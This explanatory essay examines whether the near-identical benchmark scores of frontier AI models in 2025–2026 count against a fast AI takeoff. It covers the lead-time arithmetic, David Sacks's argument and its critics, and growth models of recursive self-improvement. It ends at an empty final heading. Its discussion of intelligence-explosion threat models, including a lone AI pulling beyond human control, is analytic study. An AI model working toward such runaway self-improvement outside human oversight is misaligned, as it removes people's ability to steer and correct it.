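# How much differences between frontier AI models matter for AI progress and takeoff speed

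## What is being compared, and why it bears on takeoff

A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date. In late November 2026, three American companies make the leading ones: Anthropic (the Claude models), OpenAI (GPT) and Google (Gemini). Meta, Elon Musk's xAI and a group of Chinese companies that includes Alibaba, Moonshot and DeepSeek are behind them. New models come out so often that a ranking is out of date within weeks. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) dates Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 to 9 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 17 November and Google's Gemini 4 Neon to 18 November. Amar Ujala's *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026) counts a total of twelve models launched by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in the six weeks up to 18 November.

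The leading models score almost the same on indexes of overall ability. The best public models from Anthropic and OpenAI tie at about 174 on the index from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. On a competing index from the company Artificial Analysis, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led by one point early in the month, as Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) reported, and then lost first place to Fable 5.2, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. The blogger thezvi notes in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Fable 5.2 leads only at its maximum effort setting, and that the top models all tie one step lower.

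Public rankings leave out withheld models, which a developer uses itself or shares with a few partners but does not release generally. Parekh reports that OpenAI has at least one, an internal model that already does better than GPT-6.2 Astra on the company's own measure of how well a model predicts text. Open-weight models are those whose trained parameters anyone can download. None of the November flagships from the three leaders is open-weight.

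Some observers conclude from the models' close scores that the choice of model hardly matters, and that no company's AI is improving itself fast enough to leave the others behind. Others reply that small leads can grow large, or that what matters is how much AI speeds up AI research rather than which model is ahead.

### Three questions about one gap

Part of this disagreement comes from running three questions together.

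The most practical question is whether a user should care which model to pick. Models with the same overall score can have different strengths, so a tie does little to answer this. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found OpenAI's earlier flagship ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 overall but behind it at programming. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, rank its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first overall on a set of professional tasks built by the research firm SemiAnalysis, but call it bad at software engineering. Prices differ more than scores do. OpenAI claims that GPT-6.2 Astra beat Fable 5.2 on a test of professional work at about 5% of the cost per task, though IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) notes that the company ran Fable at its maximum setting and its own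 model at a lower one.

A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The same model can do well in one harness and poorly in another, so in practice users choose a model and a harness together. Oracle selection is the score a user would get by knowing in advance which model does best on each question. Nobody knows this, so the score is an upper limit on what careful choosing could achieve.

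Whether differences between developers affect the overall pace of AI progress is a separate and harder question, because the answer depends on what would have happened without a given developer. Suppose the leading developer closed tomorrow, with its nearest rival two months behind. If the rival works independently, the world loses about two months at first, and progress then continues at the rival's pace. If the rival has relied on the leader's ideas, the loss is larger. The spread of knowledge from one developer to its rivals is called spillover, and it happens through published papers, departing employees and the products themselves. One channel is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. If a leader's discoveries spill over quickly, its rivals will stay close behind. A small gap is therefore as compatible with the leader having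 made most of the discoveries as with several developers having made the same ones independently.

The closeness of frontier developers is also used as evidence about takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it. If AI already sped up research a great deal, the company with the best AI might be expected to pull away, and no company visibly is. But developers would also stay close if AI sped up all of their research by the same amount. The strength of this evidence therefore depends on why the developers are close, which cannot be determined from a ranking.

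These questions can have different answers. A law firm could gain a lot by switching models if all developers are equal and takeoff is imminent, but also if takeoff never comes.

### Measuring the distance

Developers compare models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks. Any single benchmark eventually stops distinguishing between models because they all score near 100%. The 174 figure comes from Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI), which avoids this problem by combining a model's results on many benchmarks (41 in Epoch AI's June 2026 overview) into a single score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the statistical method, which places model ability and benchmark difficulty on one scale and infers difficulty from the results of models that took several of the same tests. The units are arbitrary (Epoch set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5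 at 150), so a score is meaningful only in comparison with other scores.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, uses a more tangible unit, the 50% time horizon. A model with a four-hour horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled human four hours, however long the model itself runs. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, it found that five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of the time horizon. If that ratio still held, a model two points ahead would have a time horizon about a third longer.

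With a scale in hand one can define the two quantities that most of the argument turns on. The capability gap is the difference between two models' measured ability on one date. The lead time is how long the second developer takes to match what the first already has. The gap comes in points and the lead in months, and the conversion between them is a division:

lead time = capability gap ÷ the rate at which the follower improves

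The same gap in scores can be a long or short lead in time, depending on how fast models improve. In a hypothetical case, developer A's model scores 106 and developer B's scores 100. B would need a year to reach 106 if its models improved by 6 points a year, but only three months if they improved by 24 points a year.

If B instead trails by exactly three months in both worlds, the gap is 1.5 points where progress is slow and 6 points where it is fast. The philosopher Toby Ord warns of this effect in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), saying that AI-driven research would widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind. When progress is faster, a given gap in points represents a shorter lead in months, and a given lead in months represents a wider gap in points. Someone who says that acceleration "brings developers closer" or "drives them apart" therefore has to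 say whether they mean the gap in points or the lead in months.

Real progress has changed speed in this way. Epoch AI estimates that the best ECI score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 a year afterward, so a two-point gap equaled three months of progress at the earlier rate and equals about seven weeks at the later one. Anthropic's record is consistent with this. In Epoch AI's table of scores, Claude 2 was nearly 7 points below OpenAI's GPT-4 in July 2023, and Anthropic took more than seven months to draw level, in February 2024. In April 2026 its best released model was about 6 points below GPT-5.5 Pro, and it drew level in under seven weeks. The error ranges on these scores run to several points and are widest for the early models, so the comparison shows that Anthropic closed the later gap faster, but not precisely how much faster.

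It also shows how withheld models complicate the comparison. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) recounts that in the same April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which partner organisations had already been using to find software flaws ahead of its public release. Judged by the models the two companies had rather than the ones they sold, Anthropic may not have been behind at all.

The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark data may be only ordinal, meaning that it shows which of two models is better but not by how much. If so, a six-point gap near the bottom of the scale need not represent the same difference in ability as a six-point gap near the top. Epoch AI treats equal differences on the ECI as equally impressive "in theory", but warns that other things people care about need not rise in proportion to it. This objection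 affects lead time less than it affects the gap, because dating when a follower caught up requires knowing only which model is better, and ordinal data can show that.

### Recursive self-improvement and takeoff

A lead of seven weeks could matter in AI, though it would be trivial in most industries, because of an argument the British mathematician I. J. Good made in 1965, which Ord quotes. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good wrote, "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines". He expected the result to be an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind.

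Ord points out that the explosion depends on a premise Good left implicit, which is that the process has to repeat. The first machine designs a second, the second designs a third, and each is better at design than the last. Good's passage doesn't specify how large each improvement is or how long each round takes. The gains might grow, or they might shrink until the process stalls. A round might take a year if each new system needs a long training run, or it might take much less. Good's argument shows that a loop could exist, but not that it would lead to an explosion.

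Recursive self-improvement is the modern name for the loop in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. People use the phrase for very different degrees of automation. Ord applies it to everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and includes cases where the gains soon die out. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, some AI companies likewise count any feedback from AI into model improvement, while others reserve the term for a fully autonomous process. In the same article, the computer scientist John Thickstun observes that researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

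By the broad definition, recursive self-improvement is already under way. Anthropic says that Claude leads 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. OpenAI says it has built an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Both claims come from the companies themselves, and neither describes a loop without humans in it. The broad definition is more useful here because it treats self-improvement as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no question. That degree is called feedback strength, which is how much a gain in AI ability speeds up the next gain. Economists write it as the exponent *r* in the growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup>, where *A* is AI ability and *k* is a constant.

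The loop might produce a takeoff, which counts as fast if AI goes from roughly human-level research ability to far beyond it in months or less, and as gradual if this takes years or decades. Some evidence suggests that AI has not yet reached human level. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two at the top of the ECI. Two models can therefore be equally capable and both still be below human level. However, Epoch's work differs from an AI company's, and a model might reach human level at training other models before it does at writing reports about them.

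The speed of a takeoff does not by itself determine how many developers take part in it, though the phrase "fast takeoff" often suggests a single company pulling ahead. The number depends on how long the leader's lead is compared with the takeoff. A leader might be three months ahead of its nearest rival. If the takeoff lasts two months, the leader finishes before the rival begins, and one developer has AI far beyond human level while everyone else's is still near it. If the takeoff lasts six years, the rival reaches each stage three months late, and the takeoff is shared. A fast takeoff can also be shared if the leads are only days long. A gradual one could belong to a single developer if the others ran out of money or chips, or if a government stopped them.

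The lead can change during takeoff. Spillover shortens it, but it may grow if the leader stops releasing its best models. At the recent pace of about 15 ECI points a year, a gap of one or two points between released models is a lead of about three to seven weeks. For one developer to go through takeoff alone from that position, takeoff would have to last only a few weeks, the lead would have to grow during it, or the true lead would have to be longer than the released models suggest.

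## The view that similar models count against a fast takeoff

On 9 August 2025, two days after OpenAI released GPT-5, David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's special adviser on AI and crypto, wrote on X that "the Doomer narratives were wrong". By "doomers" he meant people who expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. He said they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which the leading model would improve itself, leave all others behind and quickly become a godlike superintelligence. He thought the opposite was happening and called the situation "Goldilocks", as Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* reported.

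He cited three observations. First, the leading models scored about the same on benchmarks. Second, companies kept overtaking one another with each new version, which in his view "shouldn't be possible if one achieves rapid take-off". Third, models were specialising in coding, maths or personality, whereas on the doomers' account one model should have been getting better than the rest at everything.

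Overtaking is the best evidence of the three. Two companies could be tied on a single day even if one were about to pull far ahead. But if better AI made a company's research much faster, the company leading in spring would probably have a bigger lead by autumn. In 2025, the spring leader had often lost its lead by then.

Sacks also thought that models still needed people to supply the context and prompts, check the output and repeat the process, and that they were "still at zero" when it came to setting their own objectives. If so, human staff would slow the self-improvement loop even at a company with a clear lead. This is now the most outdated part of the post. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents, though people at Anthropic still supervise the research.

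Sacks wrote that the race was "highly dynamic so this could change", and that the market might shrink to a few companies once the investment boom ended. He was mainly interested in who would hold power. He feared an alliance between one dominant company and the state, and welcomed the competition among "5 major American companies" at the frontier. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Trump's AI czar plants flag in 'doomer' debate*, noted that it wasn't clear which five he meant.

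Sacks quoted the entrepreneur Balaji Srinivasan, who expected a balance of power between "various human/AI fusions" because many models from many factions had converged on similar abilities. Srinivasan did not expect any single AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do any intellectual work a person can) to dominate. The economist Tyler Cowen reprinted Sacks's whole post with approval in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct*. Cowen was pleased with GPT-5 but thought it counted against the more extreme scenarios, both utopian and destructive. He found the replies to Sacks "rather unconvincing" but didn't say what was wrong with them, so his endorsement adds no new support for the argument. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, went further than Sacks and called the notion of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong", but how close companies are to one another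 has little bearing on when AGI will arrive.

### What Yudkowsky and Bostrom predicted

The people Sacks was arguing against did think one project might leave all the others behind, but they expected this at a later stage than AI had reached in 2025. Sacks omits that condition from his summary.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and one of the earliest to warn of catastrophe, argued in a 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson on the blog *Overcoming Bias* that an AI able to improve its own design could cross a threshold beyond which each improvement led to more than one further improvement. A single system might then go from unremarkable to overwhelming in weeks or even hours. He compared this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942 by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. The chain reaction died out while the pile was small, but grew by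 itself once the pile was big enough for each fission to cause, on average, slightly more than one other.

On this view, a calm period before the threshold is weak evidence about what follows it. But Sacks's side can also use the analogy. Fermi's team could tell from their instruments that the threshold was near, because each added layer made the reaction die out more slowly. A sceptic can fairly ask for an equivalent measurement in AI. It would have to measure how much AI speeds up research inside a company, which a ranking of released models doesn't do.

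In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom thought that whether one project goes through a takeoff alone depends on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the project's lead. In his view, one project would almost certainly be alone in a takeoff of hours, days or weeks, and several could share one of many years or decades. Anything in between could go either way, including a takeoff of a few months, which most people would call fast. Bostrom also looked at past technology races, such as the one for the atomic bomb, which the Soviet Union first tested four years after the United States. Since an ordinary lead can be enough, he didn't need to predict that the leading models would drift apart before the takeoff, so he isn't contradicted by their remaining similar as of August 2025.

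The closest earlier argument to Sacks's is Hanson's 2008 reply to Yudkowsky. Hanson held that progress comes mostly from many small improvements, made in many places, which others copy, buy or trade, so one project could pull away only by out-inventing the rest of the world combined. Yudkowsky answered that early AIs would have such different designs that one could not easily use another's improvements.

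Events have favoured Hanson on that point. The leading companies train broadly similar systems by broadly similar methods, and when one company's system does something new, the others' products can soon do it too. Krishnan compares this to the four-minute mile. But Hanson also thought change could be very fast. He argued from the much faster growth that followed the arrival of farming and then of industry, and thought a comparable jump might leave the world economy doubling every month or faster. He and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about whether the gains would stay in one place. Someone can agree with Hanson about how improvements spread and still expect a very fast takeoff shared by many developers.

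### From "no one has" to "no one will"

Written out in steps, with the ones Sacks left unstated filled in, the argument looks like this:

1. If a developer's AI were already improving itself at a runaway pace, its models would have pulled away from everyone else's.
2. No developer's models have pulled away.
3. So no developer's AI is improving itself at a runaway pace.
4. Whatever has kept developers close will go on doing so once AI does most of the research.
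5. So no developer will run away from the rest.

The first three steps are sound for August 2025, with one reservation. Premise 2 covers all of a developer's models, including those it withholds, but the public sees only the released ones. Release dates alone can make developers appear to overtake each other often. Suppose two developers' internal models both improve by one point a month, with A always one month ahead of B. Each releases its latest model every four months, and B's releases fall midway between A's. A starts by releasing a model that scores 1. Two months later B releases one that scores 2, then A one that scores 5, then B one that scores 6. The lead among released models changes every two months, even though A's internal model is always better than B's.

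This can hide only a short lead. If A were more than two months ahead, B's releases would stop overtaking A's. Regular overtaking therefore rules out a long lead, provided both companies promptly release the best they have. That condition probably held closely enough in 2025 for Sacks's argument, and hardly anyone on the other side believed that a company was hiding a runaway AI. Anthropic, which has more reason than most to advertise its progress, wrote in 2026 that AI was speeding up its work but that full recursive self-improvement was "not there yet". Sacks thus established that no developer had a runaway private advantage by the summer of 2025.

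The disagreement is over premise 4, which Sacks did not argue for. He may not have meant to, given his caveat that things could change. Defending the premise would require showing that knowledge will keep reaching rivals faster than the leader adds to it, even when the leader's research runs at several times today's speed. It would also require assuming that the leader keeps selling its best models, or that rivals don't depend on those sales. And there must be no threshold of the kind Yudkowsky describes, because past experience would stop being a guide after it.

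Step 5 implies that there will be no fast takeoff only if a fast takeoff requires one developer to pull far ahead of the others. Hanson's position is a counterexample to that premise. Srinivasan's balance of power, with its human/AI fusions, also assumes that people control the AIs, which doesn't follow from several AIs being equally capable.

The fact that different models lead in different areas is weaker evidence against a fast takeoff than it looks. It would count against one if a self-improving AI had to be the best at everything, but a model needs only to be good at AI research to speed it up. A developer could tie with its rivals overall, trail them in writing and medicine, and still lead in AI research, which helps it build its next model. Specialisation is consistent with both no takeoff and the early stages of a takeoff driven by coding and experiments.

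### How far the evidence should move an estimate

Even if clustering doesn't rule out a later fast takeoff, it might make one less likely. Under Bayes' theorem, the size of that effect depends on how much more likely clustering would be if no fast takeoff were coming than if one were.

Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 30% chance of a fast takeoff at some later date. They think that clustering at today's stage is 80% likely if a takeoff is coming and 90% likely if it isn't. These numbers are assumptions chosen for illustration. After seeing the models cluster, the chance of a fast takeoff is

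(0.30 × 0.80) ÷ (0.30 × 0.80 + 0.70 × 0.90) = 0.24 ÷ 0.87 ≈ 28%

The estimate falls by two points, because both views made clustering likely in the first place.

Clustering is strong evidence against a fast takeoff only if it would be surprising with a takeoff on the way. If clustering were only 30% likely in that case, an initial 30% probability of a fast takeoff would drop to about 13%. If it were 10% likely, the probability would drop to about 5%. Some people had reason to use numbers like these. Anyone who thought in 2008 that takeoff would come from a secret insight in one small laboratory should not have expected half a dozen companies to be selling similar models just before it. Nor should anyone who thought that self-improvement would build up over many years, with the leader's advantage growing visibly throughout. Both should now be much less confident than they were. Someone who,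 like Bostrom, expected an ordinary race until shortly before takeoff should hardly change their mind.

Clustering supports Sacks's claim that no one company will dominate more strongly than it supports the claim that AI won't take off quickly. For example, suppose the 30% is split evenly, into a 15% chance that one developer goes through a fast takeoff alone and a 15% chance that several go through it together. If clustering is 60% likely in the first case and certain in the second, the average is still 80%. Observing clustering then lowers the chance of a lone takeoff from 15% to about 10% and raises the chance of a shared one from 15% to about 17%.

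Fifteen months after Sacks's post, the top models are still tied, but the monthly ties shouldn't be counted as separate evidence. If the same spillover keeps the developers close each month, a fifteenth tie is almost certain after the first fourteen. Applying the same small update fifteen times would lower the 30% too far, to about 7%. A tie would be stronger evidence if it persisted after an important change, such as AI taking over most of the research at one company but not at the others.

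### Replies, and what has changed since

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz conceded in 2025 that the competition was closer than expected. But he argued that the models were not interchangeable and were still improving, and noted that regular users changed their main model several times a year because each new one was better. He compared people who thought the absence of AGI had refuted predictions of it to someone who hears in 1906 that the risk of a great-power war is rising and declares in 1911 that the warning was false.

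A defender of Sacks can answer that if a year without a fast takeoff never counts against the prediction of one, people can go on making that prediction indefinitely. This objection is fair against predictions with neither a date nor a warning sign. It is weaker against predictions tied to a condition, such as AI doing most of the work of AI research, because those can be proven wrong if the condition is met and no fast takeoff follows.

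AI companies have moved closer to recursive self-improvement in 2026, and both sides can use this as evidence. In February, after Anthropic and OpenAI had released upgraded models in the same week, thezvi, in *AI #155*, agreed with the policy analyst Dean Ball that recursive self-improvement "is here and it is happening". If they are right, a weak form of self-improvement can coexist with a close race, so a close race doesn't prove that self-improvement isn't happening. Sacks's defenders can respond that AI did little of the leading companies' research when he wrote his post. Anthropic now reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average between 2021 and 2025, yet the company still hasn't left OpenAI or Google behind. This is a better test of Sacks's view than the one available in 2025, though it would be better still if Anthropic's rivals weren't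 also using strong coding agents.

The similarity of frontier models has not reassured everyone in the industry. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Alexandr Wang, the head of AI at Meta, warned in November 2026 that coming models could automate AI research and improve themselves beyond human capabilities. Meta is not among the leaders, so Wang was not promoting his own company's lead.

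Sacks's description of the field changed over the year. In July he was worried by Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, which he described as "scoring at or near the frontier". Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) reported that the model beat Anthropic's and OpenAI's in blind tests of front-end coding (building the visible part of a website), and that Moonshot planned to make it open-weight. This fits the 2025 argument well, though front-end coding is a narrow test. By September, however, Sacks was describing a duopoly of Anthropic and OpenAI instead of five vigorous competitors. He said both were ahead in market share, revenue growth and model ability, according to the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) had taken a similar view in the spring, arguing that only five companies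 had been able to spend the billions that a leading model costs, and that three of them had little to show for it.

The first half of the argument still holds with two companies that keep overtaking each other, since neither has pulled far ahead. The balance of power looks more fragile with two companies than with five. But the duopoly didn't last long either. Within two months Google briefly led one of the main overall rankings, and thezvi, in *AI #196*, describes the feedback on its next model, Gemini 4 Neon, as remarkably positive. The number of leading companies has changed too quickly to project far ahead from either the five of 2025 or the two of September.

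The September remarks were part of a dispute over whether to slow down. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for the industry to "pace the frontier", and OpenAI's Sam Altman had agreed. Sacks replied that if their unreleased models were dangerous enough to justify slowing down, they should do it themselves without asking for regulation, since "you are the ones setting it", as The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* quotes him. Bolt (2026), in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*, reports that he noted the two companies' claim that recursive self-improvement is widening their lead. If true, the claim would undercut what he wrote in 2025, but he used it to put the responsibility on the companies. He still thinks the fears are overblown, and told CBS News, in *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, that they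 were "becoming a panic" and that the risks could be managed.

His concern about concentrated power has stayed the same. In August he wrote that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, whereas he himself thinks it is "too powerful to centralize". Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI,’* that Amodei agrees AI tends to concentrate economic power because of the computing it requires, but says this is very different from only one or a few companies surviving. Amodei added that open models help only in part, because they need computing power too. On that account, if a few companies owned most of the chips, power could be distributed very unequally even when models had similar scores.

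Sacks has also warned all year that America could lose the AI race to China. *America could 'lose the AI race' because of too much 'pessimism'* (Bove, 2026) reports that he said so at Davos in January, and he repeated the warning in response to Kimi K3. These warnings are hard to reconcile with the 2025 argument. If followers reliably catch up within weeks or months, a country that falls behind can too, unless a temporary lead in models brings something longer-lasting, such as customers, chip sales or military advantage.

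## The view that the strength of the feedback decides, not the gap

Sacks and the people he criticised disagreed about whether one company would leave the others behind. On a third view, whether AI takes off depends on feedback strength, or how much each gain speeds up the next, and has little to do with the gap between companies. With strong enough feedback, several equal developers could take off together. A developer two years ahead of everyone else could hand all its research to AI and still not take off if the feedback is too weak.

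Yudkowsky (2008), in *Recursive Self-Improvement*, described the rise in AI capability he expected as both "fast" and "local". His dispute with Hanson was about "local", whereas the strength of the feedback bears on "fast". METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026) avoids recursive self-improvement as a technical term because people use it so differently. It instead examines whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration", in which progress keeps speeding up without more people or chips.

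### Where the exponent comes from

The growth equation d*A*/d*t* = *kA*<sup>*r*</sup> gives three kinds of growth, depending on the feedback strength *r*. If *r* is 1, doubling *A* doubles the speed of progress, so *A* grows exponentially, by the same percentage every year. If *r* is below 1, the percentage growth rate falls as *A* rises. If *r* is above 1, each doubling comes sooner than the one before.

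Ord derives *r* from a model of research that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995:

d*A*/d*t* = δ*L*<sup>λ</sup>*A*<sup>1−β</sup>

*L* is the number of researchers and δ is the productivity of each. In this version, *A* is efficiency, the amount of AI work a developer gets from a given amount of computing.

The exponent λ, which is at most 1, accounts for the duplicated work and the need to coordinate when people work in parallel. With λ = 0.6, twice as many researchers make progress only about 1.5 times as fast. The exponent β reflects how much harder new ideas become to find as the easy ones run out. With β = 0.9, each doubling of *A* nearly halves the percentage growth that a team of fixed size can achieve. With β = 0.4, it cuts that growth by about a quarter.

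As long as people do the research, better AI doesn't add researchers. Once AI does it, the number of researchers is the developer's computing power multiplied by *A*, because AI that is twice as efficient supplies twice as many researchers on the same chips. *A* then enters the equation twice, with exponent λ through the number of researchers and exponent 1 − β through the difficulty of new ideas. Multiplying the two powers means adding their exponents, so on fixed computing power

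*r* = 1 + λ − β

This is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β, which means that the extra researchers more than make up for the extra difficulty. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.9, *r* is 0.7 and growth is slower than exponential. With the same λ and β = 0.4, *r* is 1.2 and growth is explosive. If the first doubling of *A* takes a year in each case, the later ones take this long:

| | *r* = 0.7 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
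|---|---|---|---|
| Second doubling | 15 months | 12 months | 10 months |
| Tenth doubling | 6.5 years | 1 year | 3.4 months |
| All ten doublings (about a thousandfold gain) | 30 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

With *r* = 1.2, the doubling times shrink so quickly that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. The curve of *A* then has a vertical asymptote, a date before which *A* passes every finite level. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models expects this to happen. They expect the equation to stop fitting reality before that date.

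The table also shows that explosive growth in the mathematical sense need not be fast. A thousandfold gain over nearly six years would not count as a takeoff of months or less. Speed also depends on the constant *k*. If the first doubling took a month, ten doublings would take two and a half years with *r* = 0.7 and about six months with *r* = 1.2. Ord notes that if AI only made research ten times faster, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would still bring a decade of progress at the human rate, which he considers dangerous.

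The formula for *r* has no term for rivals. Developers who use similar methods should have similar values of λ and β, so they would tend to be on the same side of the threshold. A developer with twice as many chips has a larger *k*, and with λ = 0.6 it progresses about 1.5 times as fast from the same starting point, but its *r* is the same.

Ord points out that the derivation describes an "efficiency explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion, because the AI researchers become cheaper to run and more numerous but no smarter. He regards it as something of a lower bound, since AI could also work on making itself more intelligent. The derivation also holds computing power fixed. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats the software loop as only one of several feedback loops, and if better AI also led to better or more plentiful chips, the total feedback would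 be stronger than *r* alone indicates.

### The time it takes to go round the loop

In a differential equation like this one, every gain speeds up research immediately. In practice, a developer has to train, test and deploy a better model before it can help build the next one. Ord calls the time taken by one round of this feedback loop the "generation time" and shows that it changes what kinds of growth are possible.

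If the generation time is always six months, two years contain four rounds. Each round may produce an enormous gain, but each gain is finite, so their total is too. The same reasoning applies to any finite period, so *A* never becomes infinite, however strong the feedback. This is also true if the generation time falls at first but never drops below some minimum, such as a day.

For a vertical asymptote, the rounds must shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time. Ord takes an example from Ray Solomonoff, who in 1985 imagined AI researchers that kept doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one and the third six months, so infinitely many doublings take four years in total. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real generation times could shrink towards zero like this. Designing a successor to current chip-making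 machines can take decades, and designing better pretraining (the long first stage of training a model) takes months. An AI can redesign its own harness in seconds, but if the model inside stays the same, the improvements probably run out soon.

Growth can still be faster than exponential when the generation time is fixed. If *A* started at 10 and was squared every six months, it would reach 100 million in a year and a half. Ord considers it plausible that progress would begin at the human rate and speed up as AI shortens the loop. Once the loop can't get any shorter, progress would continue at a fast but steady exponential rate until it levels off near some limit.

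*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) reaches a similar result using a reproduction number, a measure borrowed from the study of epidemics. It compares how much a gain in AI speeds up research with how much harder research has become. When the number is above 1, the effects of each gain grow from one development cycle to the next. In Ord's notation it corresponds to λ divided by β, which is about 0.67 in the slow case above and 1.5 in the explosive one. Burtsev finds that the effect of a gain can multiply by no more than the reproduction number in one cycle. With a value of 1.5 and a six-month cycle, the effect could grow by at most half every six months, however many chips or researchers were added.

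These results rule out infinite progress in finite time, which almost nobody predicted, but they don't rule out a takeoff within months. Whether takeoff could be that fast depends much more on the minimum generation time than on the absence of an asymptote. A fast takeoff would be possible with a minimum of one week, but not with a minimum of one year.

### Measuring the feedback

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, try to work out from data whether the threshold has been reached. Their basic tool is the elasticity, the percentage by which one quantity changes when another rises by 1%. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps researchers find better algorithms. If 1% better algorithms made AI 2% more capable, and each 1% gain in capability sped up discovery by 0.4%, the strength of this loop would be 2 × 0.4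 = 0.8.

Existing discoveries also make new ones easier or harder to find whether or not AI takes part, which forms a second, shorter loop. Cunningham and colleagues multiply the elasticities around each loop and add the products. If the sum is above 1, the acceleration is self-sustaining. Ord's formula is a special case in which the short loop contributes 1 − β, the loop through AI contributes λ, and the sum is *r*.

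To make the condition measurable, they rearrange it into a product of three numbers:

return to research × research effort gained from better AI × capability gained from better algorithms > 1

They estimate the return to research by dividing the growth of algorithmic efficiency by the growth of research inputs. In the estimates they use, the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls to a third each year, while staff and chips for research roughly triple, so the ratio is about 1. In Ord's scenario, where AI does all the research, a ratio of exactly 1 would mean that λ equals β and *r* is 1, the border between progress slowing down and exploding.

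The estimate for the capability gained from better algorithms is 6.5, which means that doubling algorithmic efficiency adds about 4.5 ECI points. It comes from Epoch AI's data on how ECI scores rise with training compute, and relies on the assumption that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises scores as much as doubling compute.

They know least about the remaining number, the research effort gained from better AI, so they calculate how large it would have to be for the feedback to sustain itself. Each additional ECI point would have to make a developer's research at least 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15). For instance, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had raised its research productivity by at least 15%.

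A rough check suggests that the real figure is lower than 15% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding agent. Anthropic's engineers later estimated in a survey that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. A gain of 15% per point would have made them more than nine times as productive. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high, and conclude that the acceleration was not self-sustaining over that period.

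That conclusion is less secure than the gap between 9% and 15% suggests. The same paper also lists an estimate of algorithmic progress of tenfold a year, which covers the whole training process and not just pretraining. Using that estimate instead of threefold doubles the return to research and lowers the threshold to about 7% per point, below the 9%. Research inputs may also have grown faster than the paper assumes, which would raise the threshold again. This calculation illustrates Ord's warning that behaviour near the border depends on differences much finer than current measurements can detect.

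Cunningham and colleagues are more confident that the feedback is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, and in July OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used to run coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The calculation also leaves out the money loop, in which better AI earns revenue that pays for more chips and data. Cunningham and colleagues expect this loop to be slower, but it adds to the total feedback.

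The feedback could weaken again if AI ran short of chips for experiments, good data, or human judgement about which ideas to pursue. It could also weaken if AI improved only part of the process. Suppose half the computing in a training run goes to a task that AI can make more efficient and half to one that it can't. Even if AI eliminated the computing needed for the first task, the whole run would be only twice as efficient. Progress would speed up for a while and then slow down on its own. In an experiment at METR, agents that tried to speed up the training of a small language model found cheap improvements at first, but their progress roughly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run, while human effort kept producing gains for longer.

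### Naam's estimate and the replies to it

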